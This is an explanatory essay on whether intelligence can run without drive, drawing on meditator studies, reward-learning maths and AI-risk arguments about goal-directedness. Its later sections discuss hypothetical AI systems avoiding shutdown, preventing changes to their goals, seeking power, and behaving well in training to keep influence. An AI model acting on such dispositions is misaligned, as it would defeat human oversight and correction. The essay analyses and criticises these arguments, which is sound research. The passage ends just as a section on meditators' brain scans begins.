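# Can intelligence run without drive? Evidence from meditators and what it means for goal-directed AI

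## What drive, goal-directedness and cognition are, and how they could separate

Drive is the internal push that makes an agent start acting, spend effort and persist without anyone telling it to. In people and other animals, it accompanies intelligence so regularly that the two are hard to tell apart, and some writers on artificial intelligence argue that any sufficiently capable agent will come to pursue goals. Others point to experienced meditators as a counterexample. Some meditators report that craving (a felt, urgent desire to get or keep a pleasant experience, or to escape an unpleasant one) has faded or gone, yet they solve problems and seem to think as well as anyone. If these reports are accurate, at least one source of drive can disappear while intelligence remains. The strength of this evidence depends on exactly what has disappeared and whether anyone else has checked.

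Martin (2020), in *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences*, interviewed 319 adults, mostly for six to twelve hours each, who described lasting changes of the kind that religious traditions call enlightenment or awakening. All had lived with the change for at least a year. Most had meditated or practised contemplative prayer, though about 14% never had. When asked how much their thoughts had diminished, people nearly always answered between 80 and 95%. They had mainly lost thoughts about themselves. They could still think a problem through, and generally believed they had become better at it. People at the far end of the continuum typically reported no emotion and no sense of deciding anything, and felt that life simply unfolded. They included a doctoral student, a young professor with a promising career and an executive who sat on institutional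 boards. Another man at that end noticed his eyes turning now and then to women sunbathing near the interview, but said that nothing further arose.

That anecdote is about as close as the interviews come to craving, since Martin asked about the sense of self, thought, emotion, perception and memory. The evidence is also self-report, and Martin found that some of it was wrong. A retired doctor described himself as deeply peaceful in a week when his father and his sister had both died. A colleague of Martin's separately questioned the doctor's girlfriend, who had seen him sleep badly, lose his appetite and tense up. Other interviewees complained of failing memories but then recalled their lives in detail. People's reports that their craving has gone, or that their mind works as well as ever, therefore need to be checked against other evidence.

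### What "having goals" can mean

Saying that someone has goals can mean that their behaviour steers towards an outcome, that something inside pushes them to act, or that they feel a craving. These three usually occur together, which is why people use one phrase for all of them.

Goal-directedness is how far a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome and keeps correcting course towards it. It describes behaviour, regardless of what the system feels, if anything. A chess program that loses a rook and finds another route to checkmate is goal-directed with respect to winning. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), which presents a formal measure for AI systems, defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities towards a given goal. This makes it different from success, since a weak player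 that does its utmost is fully goal-directed and a strong player that coasts is not. Goal-directed action also differs from habit, because it changes when the outcome stops being worth having, whereas a habit tends to continue.

Drive concerns where the effort comes from. A person can steer skilfully towards a goal that someone else has set and still never begin anything unprompted. Psychologists try to measure drive by seeing how long people keep working before they give up. In a progressive ratio task, each further reward is the same size but takes more work to earn than the last, and the experimenter records when the person quits. In the anagram persistence test, people try to make words out of jumbled letters, some of which form no word, and the experimenter records how long they keep trying. Everitt and colleagues list both among the tests of human goal-directedness and motivation. This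 overlap makes the results hard to interpret, because a person may keep going from an inner push or because the experimenter asked.

Craving is a feeling, and it is only one of several sources of drive. People also act out of interest, affection or a settled judgement that something needs doing. In Kaj Sotala's *From self to craving*, an essay on Buddhist ideas about the mind, craving is the attempt to make sure that "the self" has good feelings and avoids bad ones, and motivation without craving lacks this concern. These may not be two distinct kinds of motivation. Craving may just be ordinary motivation that is strong enough to disturb judgement, in which case losing it would make motivation less intense rather than remove a separate part of the mind.

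The experience of wanting may also be a poor guide to what produces action. In *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* (revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses Martin's professor and executive and asks how people who feel no agency can pursue careers. He proposes that people ordinarily explain their own behaviour by a self that wants things and makes them happen, and that this self is part of the brain's model of its own workings. On this account, a person who loses that part of the model will report that nobody is deciding, but the workings themselves will continue. Byrnes gives the analogy of a Roman who believes that Jupiter creates lightning. If told that Jupiter doesn't create it, the Roman will think he is being told that there is no lightning.

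Byrnes's companion essay, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, sketches a process in which each thought arises with a positive or negative charge, its valence, and the brain keeps the positive thoughts and drops the negative ones. Keeping a thought such as "being at the zoo" in mind leads to planning how to get there. This doesn't require the further thought "I want to go to the zoo". Byrnes allows the felt self some influence, because losing it breaks associations between ideas, and suggests that this is why anxiety falls after awakening. Byrnes holds this view of awakening with low confidence and has only a few hours of meditation experience. But if it is even roughly right, Martin's interviewees lost a way of experiencing their drive and kept the drive itself, so their careers are little evidence of how intelligence works without it.

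General cognition means perceiving, learning, remembering, reasoning and planning across many kinds of problem. The breadth matters because routine can hide a loss of cognition. Martin found people who reliably picked up their child from school every day but forgot doctor's appointments, and who kept written reminders on their televisions and next to their doors. Every test of cognition also takes effort, so a person who sees no reason to try may score badly even if their reasoning is intact.

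### What a study would have to measure

The claim that intelligence can separate from drive has three versions, from weaker to stronger. Each requires different evidence, but all three require measuring drive and cognition in the same people at the same time. Finding low craving in one group of meditators and good reasoning in another would not establish any version, because the people with the least craving might also reason worst.

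*Temporary separation* means that cognition continues for a while with drive reduced. To support it, a researcher would test people in the altered state and in their ordinary one, and show that drive fell while performance held. Some meditation states, such as jhanas and cessations, seem suited to this test, but they may leave little cognition to measure. A jhana is one of a series of deeply absorbed states, the early ones marked by strong pleasure and the later ones by calm. Hagerty and colleagues (2013), who recorded one experienced meditator's brain activity during jhanas, describe outside awareness dimming and inner speech fading while joy rises. A meditator absorbed in joy, with no inner speech, might not be able to do arithmetic, for example. A cessation is an event in which, as the practitioner later reports, all experience stopped. It is called an extended cessation when the meditator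 enters it deliberately and stays for minutes or longer.

*Lasting separation* means that a person or system stays competent over months or years with little drive. Mindfulness practice is the more relevant activity here because people keep it up for years. In the breath-focused form, described in a Scientific American account of Wendy Hasenkamp's brain-imaging research, the meditator attends to the sensation of breathing, notices when the mind has wandered and brings attention back. Researchers studying lasting separation would have to repeat their measurements and include long-horizon tasks outside the laboratory, which take many steps over a long time and require recovery from setbacks. They would also have to check for outside pressure, since an employer's deadlines or a family's expectations can keep a person going who would otherwise stop.

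Meditators themselves disagree about which of these they are looking at. When Martin told a Theravada Buddhist teacher about an interviewee with no emotion and no sense of agency, the teacher insisted that the man was stuck in a jhana, and entered that jhana himself so that Martin could compare his answers with the man's. The teacher changed his mind after one of his own advanced students moved into the same condition.

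*Separation from the start* is the strongest claim, that someone or something acquired competence without ever having had drive. Evidence for it has to cover the period of learning, so no one who came to meditation as an adult can establish it. Martin's interviewees entered their lasting condition at an average age of about 42, and roughly two thirds had a college degree. They had learned to read, reason and do their jobs during decades of ordinary wanting. Even the doctoral student, who was presumably still learning, was building on abilities acquired earlier, in a more driven life.

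### How reward teaches

Brains and machines learn much of what they learn from reward, and reinforcement learning is the standard account of how they do it. The learner estimates the total future reward to expect from each situation. This estimate is the situation's *value*, written V. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead is worth 0.81 now.

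Learning happens when events differ from the estimate. The size of the difference is the reward prediction error, δ (delta), for which *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the usual formula:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation, s′ the one that follows, and r the reward that arrives in between. The first two terms add up to the learner's new estimate, which includes the reward it has just received. The last term is its old estimate. The learner then moves the old estimate a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards the new one by adding αδ to V(s). Suppose α is 0.1 and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a signal whose value starts at 0. The signal's value is 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. The error shrinks as the estimate grows, and learning stops once the juice is fully predicted.

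Suppose a learner has had long practice with juice that arrives exactly 6 seconds after a light, but on one trial the juice is held back until 10 seconds. To keep the sums simple, the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1.

| Moment | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 seconds, ordinary trial: juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 seconds, late trial: no juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
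| 10 seconds, late trial: juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

On the late trial, the learner gets the same juice as always, but registers an error of about −1 at 6 seconds, when the juice doesn't come, and about +1 at 10 seconds, when it does. The errors are smaller if the learner suspects that the juice is just late. If it still has an expectation of 0.3 after 6 seconds, for example, the errors are −0.7 and +0.7.

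Some brain cells behave much as the formula describes. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, reviews recordings from midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. These neurons fire a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, fire less when it is worse, and do not respond when it is as predicted. If a reward is delayed, they fire less at the time it was expected and then fire a burst when it arrives. Monkeys and rodents also repeat actions that make their dopamine neurons fire. In Schultz's theory of ambition, each better-than-predicted reward raises the prediction, so the next burst requires an even better reward, and the agent keeps pursuing the best rewards available. Schultz adds that this mechanism may also cause restlessness and greed.

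The prediction error is a correction to an estimate, and estimates can be corrected in someone who has no wish to act on them, so it does not directly measure drive. A small error is also ambiguous. If a person's brain barely reacts when the juice fails to come, the person may learn weakly from disappointment, or may never have valued the juice much. With a value of 0.2 in place of 1, the same formula gives a dip of only −0.2, even when learning works perfectly.

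### Wanting and liking

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of drive more narrowly, as an unpleasant state, such as hunger or thirst, that pushes an animal to act. They took reward to be relief from that state. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes how experiments overturned this theory. In the 1960s, researchers found sites in rats' brains where an electric current made the animals eat or drink. On the old theory, a current that raises hunger should be a punishment, but the rats worked to switch it on. In another experiment, dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese, although they no longer needed the food. Theorists came to think that hunger does push animals to eat, but mainly by making food more attractive.

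Berridge uses *wanting* in a technical sense, for the motivational pull of a reward or a reminder of it, and distinguishes it from *liking*, the pleasure of having the reward. Berridge had expected the two to be a single process driven by dopamine. Berridge's group measured liking in rats by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food, but they showed the same signs of pleasure at sugar as before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat intensely without enjoying the food more.

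About a decade later, studies in people found that dopamine-blocking drugs reduced how much volunteers wanted more of a food or drug but did not change how pleasant they rated it. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities any more than before. Liking without much wanting also occurs, in patients with schizophrenia who rate ice cream as pleasant in the moment but place little value on getting any.

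Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation between "wanting" and "liking" only apparent. On Rolls's theory, a single specification of a goal, perhaps in the genes, has to produce both the seeking and the satisfaction, because an animal that enjoyed food but never looked for it would not survive long. Rolls also points out that "wanting" here describes conditioned approach to rewards, which is narrower than acting for a goal. The theory fairly describes the normal case, and Berridge agrees that the processes ordinarily run together, but it does less to explain the rats without dopamine. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the loss of pleasure and motivation, supports Berridge, citing animals with an excess of one type of dopamine receptor that would not work as hard for a reward but showed normal liking.

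A second distinction in Berridge matters at least as much for the meditators. He separates the cue-triggered tug from wanting in the everyday, cognitive sense, which relies on memory and on knowing what leads to what, and depends less on dopamine. The tug comes in surges. Amphetamine in the relevant brain region raises rats' dopamine for an hour, but their extra effort peaks when a reward cue appears and fades within about a minute after the cue ends. The tug can also contradict what an animal has learned about a cue. Berridge describes rats that shrank from a metal lever because its appearance had always meant a mouthful of revoltingly salty water. When drugs made them salt-deficient for the first time in their lives, they jumped on the lever and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in the new state. If they had only cognitive wanting, they would have relied on their memories and stayed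 away.

So a person could in principle lose the surges of craving and still have plans. That would fit the reports that craving can disappear while competence remains. The person's intelligence would still involve some kind of wanting.

The absence of a felt craving also does not prove that the surges have stopped. In one experiment that Berridge recounts, thirsty volunteers saw smiling or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their mood ratings did not change, but those who had seen smiling faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than after neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it. Those who had seen angry faces poured less. Cocaine users will also sometimes work for doses too weak for them to feel. A meditator can sincerely report having no cravings while cues still influence what he or she reaches for, and only a behavioural or physiological measure would reveal that influence.

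### Two models of reduced drive

"Less drive" can describe quite different changes inside an agent, and simple arithmetic brings the difference out. In one model the agent holds a value Q for each option and chooses among them by the rule

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

That is, the chance of picking option a grows exponentially with its value, and the chances are scaled to add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how strongly values affect choice. If two options are worth 3 and 1, an agent with β at 1 picks the better one 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The agent's knowledge hasn't changed, because it still values the options at 3 and 1 and could correctly say which is better every time it was asked.

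Errors compound over a long task. An agent that must make ten correct choices in a row, with no chance to fix a mistake, succeeds 28% of the time at β = 1 and about 0.25% of the time at β = 0.1. A short test of knowledge would not detect this problem.

Some biological evidence supports treating knowledge and its expression in behaviour as separate. *Putting desire on a budget* presents a single theory of dopamine that combines two accounts, one in which it governs learning what is valuable and another in which it governs how much values already learned affect behaviour. Berridge mentions drugs that make reward cues less motivating without affecting the information the cues convey.

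The rule doesn't describe apathy well, though, because lowering β makes the agent erratic, whereas people without drive mostly sit still. Subtracting effort from the value of acting helps. Suppose that getting the reward worth 3 takes effort worth 1, and that doing nothing is worth 0. With full drive, the agent gains 3 − 1 = 2 by acting. If reduced drive shrinks the reward's pull to a tenth but leaves the effort unchanged, acting is worth 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the agent does nothing, even though its estimate of the reward is still 3.

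The other model removes craving and leaves the strength of choice unchanged. Suppose a smoker, on reflection, gives smoking a value of 0 and refraining a value of 2. Craving adds 3 to smoking, so the totals are 3 for smoking and 2 for refraining. Under the same choice rule with β at 1, the probability of smoking is 73%. Without the craving, smoking's total returns to 0 and the probability falls to 12%. The agent has lost a source of drive but is as goal-directed as before. It is also more likely to choose what it values on reflection, because craving no longer adds to the value of smoking.

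Craving can also push toward something a person values on reflection. Suppose a researcher on reflection values finishing a paper at 1 and an evening's rest at 2, and a craving for recognition adds 2 to the paper. With the craving, the researcher finishes the paper, 3 against 2. Without it, the researcher rests. A colleague who saw only the unfinished paper could not tell whether the researcher had lost the craving or become apathetic, like the agent in its chair. The colleague could find out by offering something the researcher values on reflection and that takes some work to get. A researcher who had only lost the craving would get up for it, while an apathetic one would not.

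## Why capable agents are expected to become goal-directed

A researcher can stop craving recognition and still work on something worthwhile, so a person can lose a source of drive without losing their goals. Goals may be much harder to do without. Several writers on AI argue that an agent able to carry out difficult projects in the real world will be goal-directed. They write about machines, but most of their reasoning is about agents in general, so it should apply to people too.

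Some of these writers claim that capability cannot exist without goal-directedness (the *necessity claim*). Others claim that the processes that produce capable agents, such as training, deliberate design and evolution, usually make them goal-directed (the *tendency claim*). One person with intact general cognition and no goal-directedness would refute the necessity claim. That person would not refute the tendency claim, just as one smoker who lives to 100 does not refute the claim that smoking usually shortens life.

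A meditator who has lost only craving refutes neither. If she runs a business and works around its problems, she is goal-directed, whatever she feels while doing it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has described a possible counterexample to the necessity claim. It is a machine that can predict the world accurately and knows how to bring about many kinds of outcomes, but whose actions don't depend on this knowledge. It might just twitch, for example. Shah thinks that such a machine is possible in principle and that it would be intelligent, though he agrees that nobody would build one. Denying that it is intelligent because it never uses its knowledge would make the pursuit of goals part of what "intelligent" means. The necessity claim would then be true by definition, and no discovery about brains or machines could count against it.

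In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI system must have goals. But he thinks people will likely choose to build systems that do, because an AI that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has come closest to arguing that capable agents must be goal-directed. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he responded to people who thought language models seemed to have few desires and took this as evidence against earlier warnings about AI. The models of that time were also poor at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and Soares replied that these two observations were more or less the same fact.

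He uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would be natural to talk about its goals, even if we knew nothing about its insides.

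According to the argument, an agent doing a long task can't observe its whole environment or foresee everything that will go wrong. To finish, it has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and then return to the same target. An agent that switched targets at every setback would rarely finish. Soares defines wanting as returning to the same target despite obstacles, so by this definition an agent can't become good at long tasks without coming to want things.

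Small differences in persistence matter more on longer projects. An agent that returns to its original target with a probability of 0.9 after each setback has about a 12% chance of still being on course after 20 setbacks. An agent with a probability of 0.99 has about an 82% chance. After a single setback, their chances would be 90% and 99%.

Soares makes no claim about feelings. He expects the emotional make-up of the human brain to be a matter of "fiddly details" that a capable AI need not share. So a person could lose all craving without contradicting his argument, as long as they still came back to the target. He also doesn't claim that an agent will want what its training was meant to instil. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and their invention of birth control showed that descendants had never been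 their target.

One objection is that wanting in this sense may be very narrow. Soares counts a chess program as wanting checkmate to some degree, because it gets there however its opponent plays. A critic pointed out that the program will do nothing if someone turns over the board. If the program still counts as wanting to win, then we can predict little about how a system will behave in the wider world from the fact that it wants something. If it doesn't count, then a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything. Soares treats the difference as one of degree, and it does seem right to ask which obstacles a system can overcome instead of whether it wants things at all. But then an agent may be strongly goal-directed within one activity and not at all outside it.

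Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, raised a different objection. A system might be good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. One could test this by asking it about Y instead. If it answers equally well and doesn't try to promote X, then it is skilled at working out what actions lead to, and the person asking supplies the goal. Christiano added that people can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to do it. He also thought that the argument switched between two meanings of "want". Warnings about AI depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, but anyone can change what a question-answering system aims at by changing the question.

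One reply draws on Soares's earlier remark that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to get a complete plan from a single question. Imagine a plan for 20 scientific experiments in which each has ten possible results and each result calls for a different next step. Written out in advance, the plan would have 10²⁰ endings. Some results would also force the scientist to rethink the subject, and nobody can do that in advance for every possible result. A workable plan therefore has to include something that reasons as the results come in. Either that reasoner acts by itself, or people keep giving it observations and carrying out its instructions, perhaps without understanding them.

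Christiano's defenders saw little difference between asking once and asking many times. They imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how promising it looks. An AI that learned from those ratings would aim to do what the reviewer approves of, and might have no goal for how the project turned out. The reviewer would sometimes misjudge what helps, so this AI might do worse than one trained on final results, but nobody in the discussion knew how much worse.

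Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the agent. A person who gave superb advice when asked and otherwise sat still would not be goal-directed in Soares's sense, but that person and a persistent questioner could finish a long project together. Christiano's reply therefore counts against the claim that intelligence requires wanting, but much less against the narrower claim that whatever completes a long task by itself, whether a person, a machine or a team, must keep returning to its target.

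Soares restated the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online companion to the chapter "Learning to Want", they write that making AIs capable of impressive enough feats "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". They still mean that the AI will behave as though it wants things, by anticipating obstacles, adapting and staying focused, and they leave open whether it will have anything like human desires. This claim is weaker than the one Soares made in 2023, when he called success at long tasks without wanting "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", because a single counterexample would not refute a tendency.

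Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work has drawn accusations that it will destroy the world, object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theoretical arguments and parables instead of evidence. *jdp reviews iabied*, which shares some of the book's worries, complains that all of chapter three argues for a behaviourist definition of "want". The definition is useful because it replaces a question about inner life with one that an observer can test, but it can't show how often training produces agents that fit it.

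### The cost of contradictory preferences

A second argument starts with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| The agent gives up | It receives | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 |
| C | B | 2 |
| B | A | 3 |

The agent has A again and is down 3, although it preferred what it got at every step. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

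Mathematicians have proved several results of this kind, known as coherence theorems. Roughly, an agent that avoids all such sure losses must act as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. This is called maximising expected utility. Such an agent would choose an even chance of 10 units of utility or none, which averages 5, over a certain 4. The argument for goal-directedness is that very capable agents will avoid sure losses and so maximise expected utility, and that agents that do this pursue goals.

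Shah's reply is aimed at the last step. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. For a given agent, let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 for what it does at each step and would have scored 0 for anything else. By this measure, the twitching machine maximises expected utility perfectly, even though it isn't aiming at anything. Coherence rules out certain combinations of preferences, but it doesn't limit what the preferences can be about. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she started, but no one has exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

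Some defenders of the argument answer that training usually grades agents on results, and that an agent running in circles would get poor grades. This is reasonable, but it explains goal-directedness by how people train agents rather than by the theorems.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict what it will do. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code. The twitching machine does not qualify, because a short program that prints "it twitches again" predicts it just as well as one that models the whole universe and a strange utility function. Shah objected that many people without technical training best predict their laptops by imagining that they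 have goals, even though laptops are not going to take over the world. This objection is strongest if efficiency depends on who is predicting, and weaker against the other version of the proposal, which compares the lengths of the programs.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, defends a more modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness, but argues that incoherence creates pressure towards it. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but the second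 will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace's other example is an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 would have bought. If the program prefers its user to have more money and better access to the gym, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices.

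This pressure can work in three ways: an agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self with less internal conflict. An agent that used to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated new goal. It will also pursue its existing goals more forcefully because it wastes less, much as a company gets further when it stops replacing its chief executive and strategy every few weeks.

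Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace observes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that an agent will correct an inconsistency only if it can detect it, stands to lose enough from it, cares about the loss and can change its own preferences. An agent without preferences is under no such pressure, because complete indifference is coherent. Someone who doesn't care whether they have A, B or C won't pay to swap one for another, so a trader can't exploit them. The coherence argument therefore gives an agent with goals a reason to pursue them more consistently, but it doesn't explain why an agent without goals would acquire any.

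### What training selects

Training is one reason to expect capable agents to become goal-directed. In reinforcement learning, the computations that led to a rewarded action gain influence over what the system does later. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe the general principle that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected. Suppose developers reward a system for finishing long tasks. The system gets no reward if it gives up at a setback, but it sometimes succeeds if it tries another approach, and training then strengthens whatever made it try again. After training on many different tasks, the system may have a general tendency to persist.

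The earlier figures show how quickly this could happen. Suppose two tendencies start with equal influence over a system. One returns to the target after 90% of setbacks and the other after 99%, and each round of training multiplies a tendency's influence by its success rate. With 20 setbacks per task, the more persistent tendency has 87% of the influence after one round and 98% after two. With one setback per task, it has only 52% after one round. Real training is messier, but long tasks select for persistence much more strongly than short ones. Biologists use an exact formula, the Price equation, to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation accurately tracked changes in a language model's internal features during training.

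But selection acts on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three types of system that could all do well in training. One might seek reward itself. Another might have an unrelated long-term aim and behave well in training to keep its influence. A third might have a "kludge", a patchwork of habits, rules and narrow motives that each work in particular situations, such as a disposition to close every bracket it opens. Such a system need not be goal-directed as a whole.

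The argument against a patchwork of habits is that it fails in unfamiliar situations, where no habit fits. A general motive still works there, so varied training should favour general motives. But if developers train on only a few kinds of task, a handful of narrow motives could be enough. Training also can't reward behaviour that the system never tries, and it usually stops well before behaviour is optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat selection as one important influence among several, alongside the habits a language model learns from human text.

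The follow-up *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a larger omission, that an agent may reflect on its motives and change them. People do this. Someone who takes up meditation to be less driven by craving, for example, is deliberately working against a motive that evolution and decades of reward have strengthened. The selection argument explains why capable agents usually start out with strong motives, but it doesn't show that they will keep them.

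### If agents do have goals

If these arguments are right, capable agents generally have goals. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that we could then predict some of their behaviour without knowing what those goals are. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it no longer exists, so nearly every agent has a reason to survive. Resources, information and greater abilities are also useful for almost any goal. Nearly every agent also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, because a future self with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Bostrom called this overlap *instrumental convergence*, and many later writers sum up the things on this list as power.

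People do not always try to preserve their wants. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay compared many wants to a pie-making business that opens when pies are profitable and closes without resistance when they aren't. Another replied that the owner's deeper aims, such as money, status or providing for a family, do persist, and that the owner acts to protect them. Both may be right, since a person could let a craving go because doing so serves a more lasting goal, such as suffering less.

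The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the convergence argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits the argument into three claims. *Goal realisation* says that some things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* says that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were certain to get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice the others to get what is most useful for one of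 them.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical defence of convergence by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, in a certain class of models, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour choices that keep more options open. Since shutting down closes off every other option, most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Here "most" is a count over the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the outcomes. But an agent that values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down, however many of the shuffled versions would not. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers reversed is mathematically possible, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person.

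Thorstad adds a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. A sensible agent might regard Dreamland as no different from being switched off, but if so, the number of available states is a poor guide to what it would choose. This is a convincing criticism of predictions based on counting alone, but it doesn't show that training will give AI systems the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks.

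Tarsney tries to work out exactly how much of the convergence argument is right. He treats power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes, and imagines an agent that has goals and maximises expected utility, but whose goals are unknown. If one option leaves the agent with every possibility that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This supports the claim that survival and free information are useful to nearly every agent.

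Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, no measure of power can always predict which option an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might choose between two paths with the same ten possible outcomes. On one path, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, with the remaining 75% spread evenly over the other nine.

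| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither path gives more power in a sense that would let an observer predict both agents' choices. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a better guide when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, convergence may predict little. From the start, he excludes agents that value every outcome equally, which have, in effect, no final goals, so nothing is useful to them.

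### What to expect when a person's drive falls

If Soares is right, people who start to give up more easily might do almost as well as before on a short reasoning test but fail at long projects with many setbacks. People who have lost only craving should still finish such projects, and should show no loss of persistence on a separate test. It would count against Soares's argument if someone gave up quickly on tests of persistence but still completed long, difficult projects of their own with nobody pushing them. If Christiano is right that skill and wanting can separate, there should also be people who plan and reason well when asked but do little unprompted, and whose performance recovers when someone else supplies the goal and keeps asking for the next step.

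The coherence argument suggests that people whose cravings conflicted with their considered aims should choose more consistently once the cravings are gone, and so waste less money and effort. But someone who has stopped caring about outcomes altogether might also be perfectly consistent, and would feel no pressure to start caring again. Consistent choices are therefore poor evidence that a person still has goals.

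The selection argument is mainly about how agents develop, so it implies that capable agents should rarely lack drive from the start. An adult whose drive falls already has the skills and habits that years of reward produced. These should hold up best in familiar surroundings and worst in new situations where no habit fits. Selection also continues in adult life. Employers dismiss people who stop finishing their work, so a researcher who looks for low-drive meditators in demanding jobs will tend to find those who have kept their competence. A motive may also be inactive only because the person's needs are met. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the example of hunger, a powerful evolved drive that people can now satisfy cheaply. A meditator on a comfortable retreat might report little wanting for the same reason, and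 might feel it again after missing a meal.

If instrumental convergence holds for people, someone who has lost craving but kept their goals should still look after their health, earn money and seek information, at least as far as those goals require. Thorstad's distinction weakens that prediction, because the person may value simplicity or honesty more than extra money. Someone whose goals have also faded should lose interest in health, money and information, and in the extreme case, in the means of staying alive.

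## How meditators' brains respond to reward

To study what happens to people whose drive has fallen, researchers first have to show that it fell. People can be wrong about their own cravings, so several research groups have looked for signs of the change in meditators' brains, scanning them while they waited for money, tasted fruit juice or sat in a jhana.

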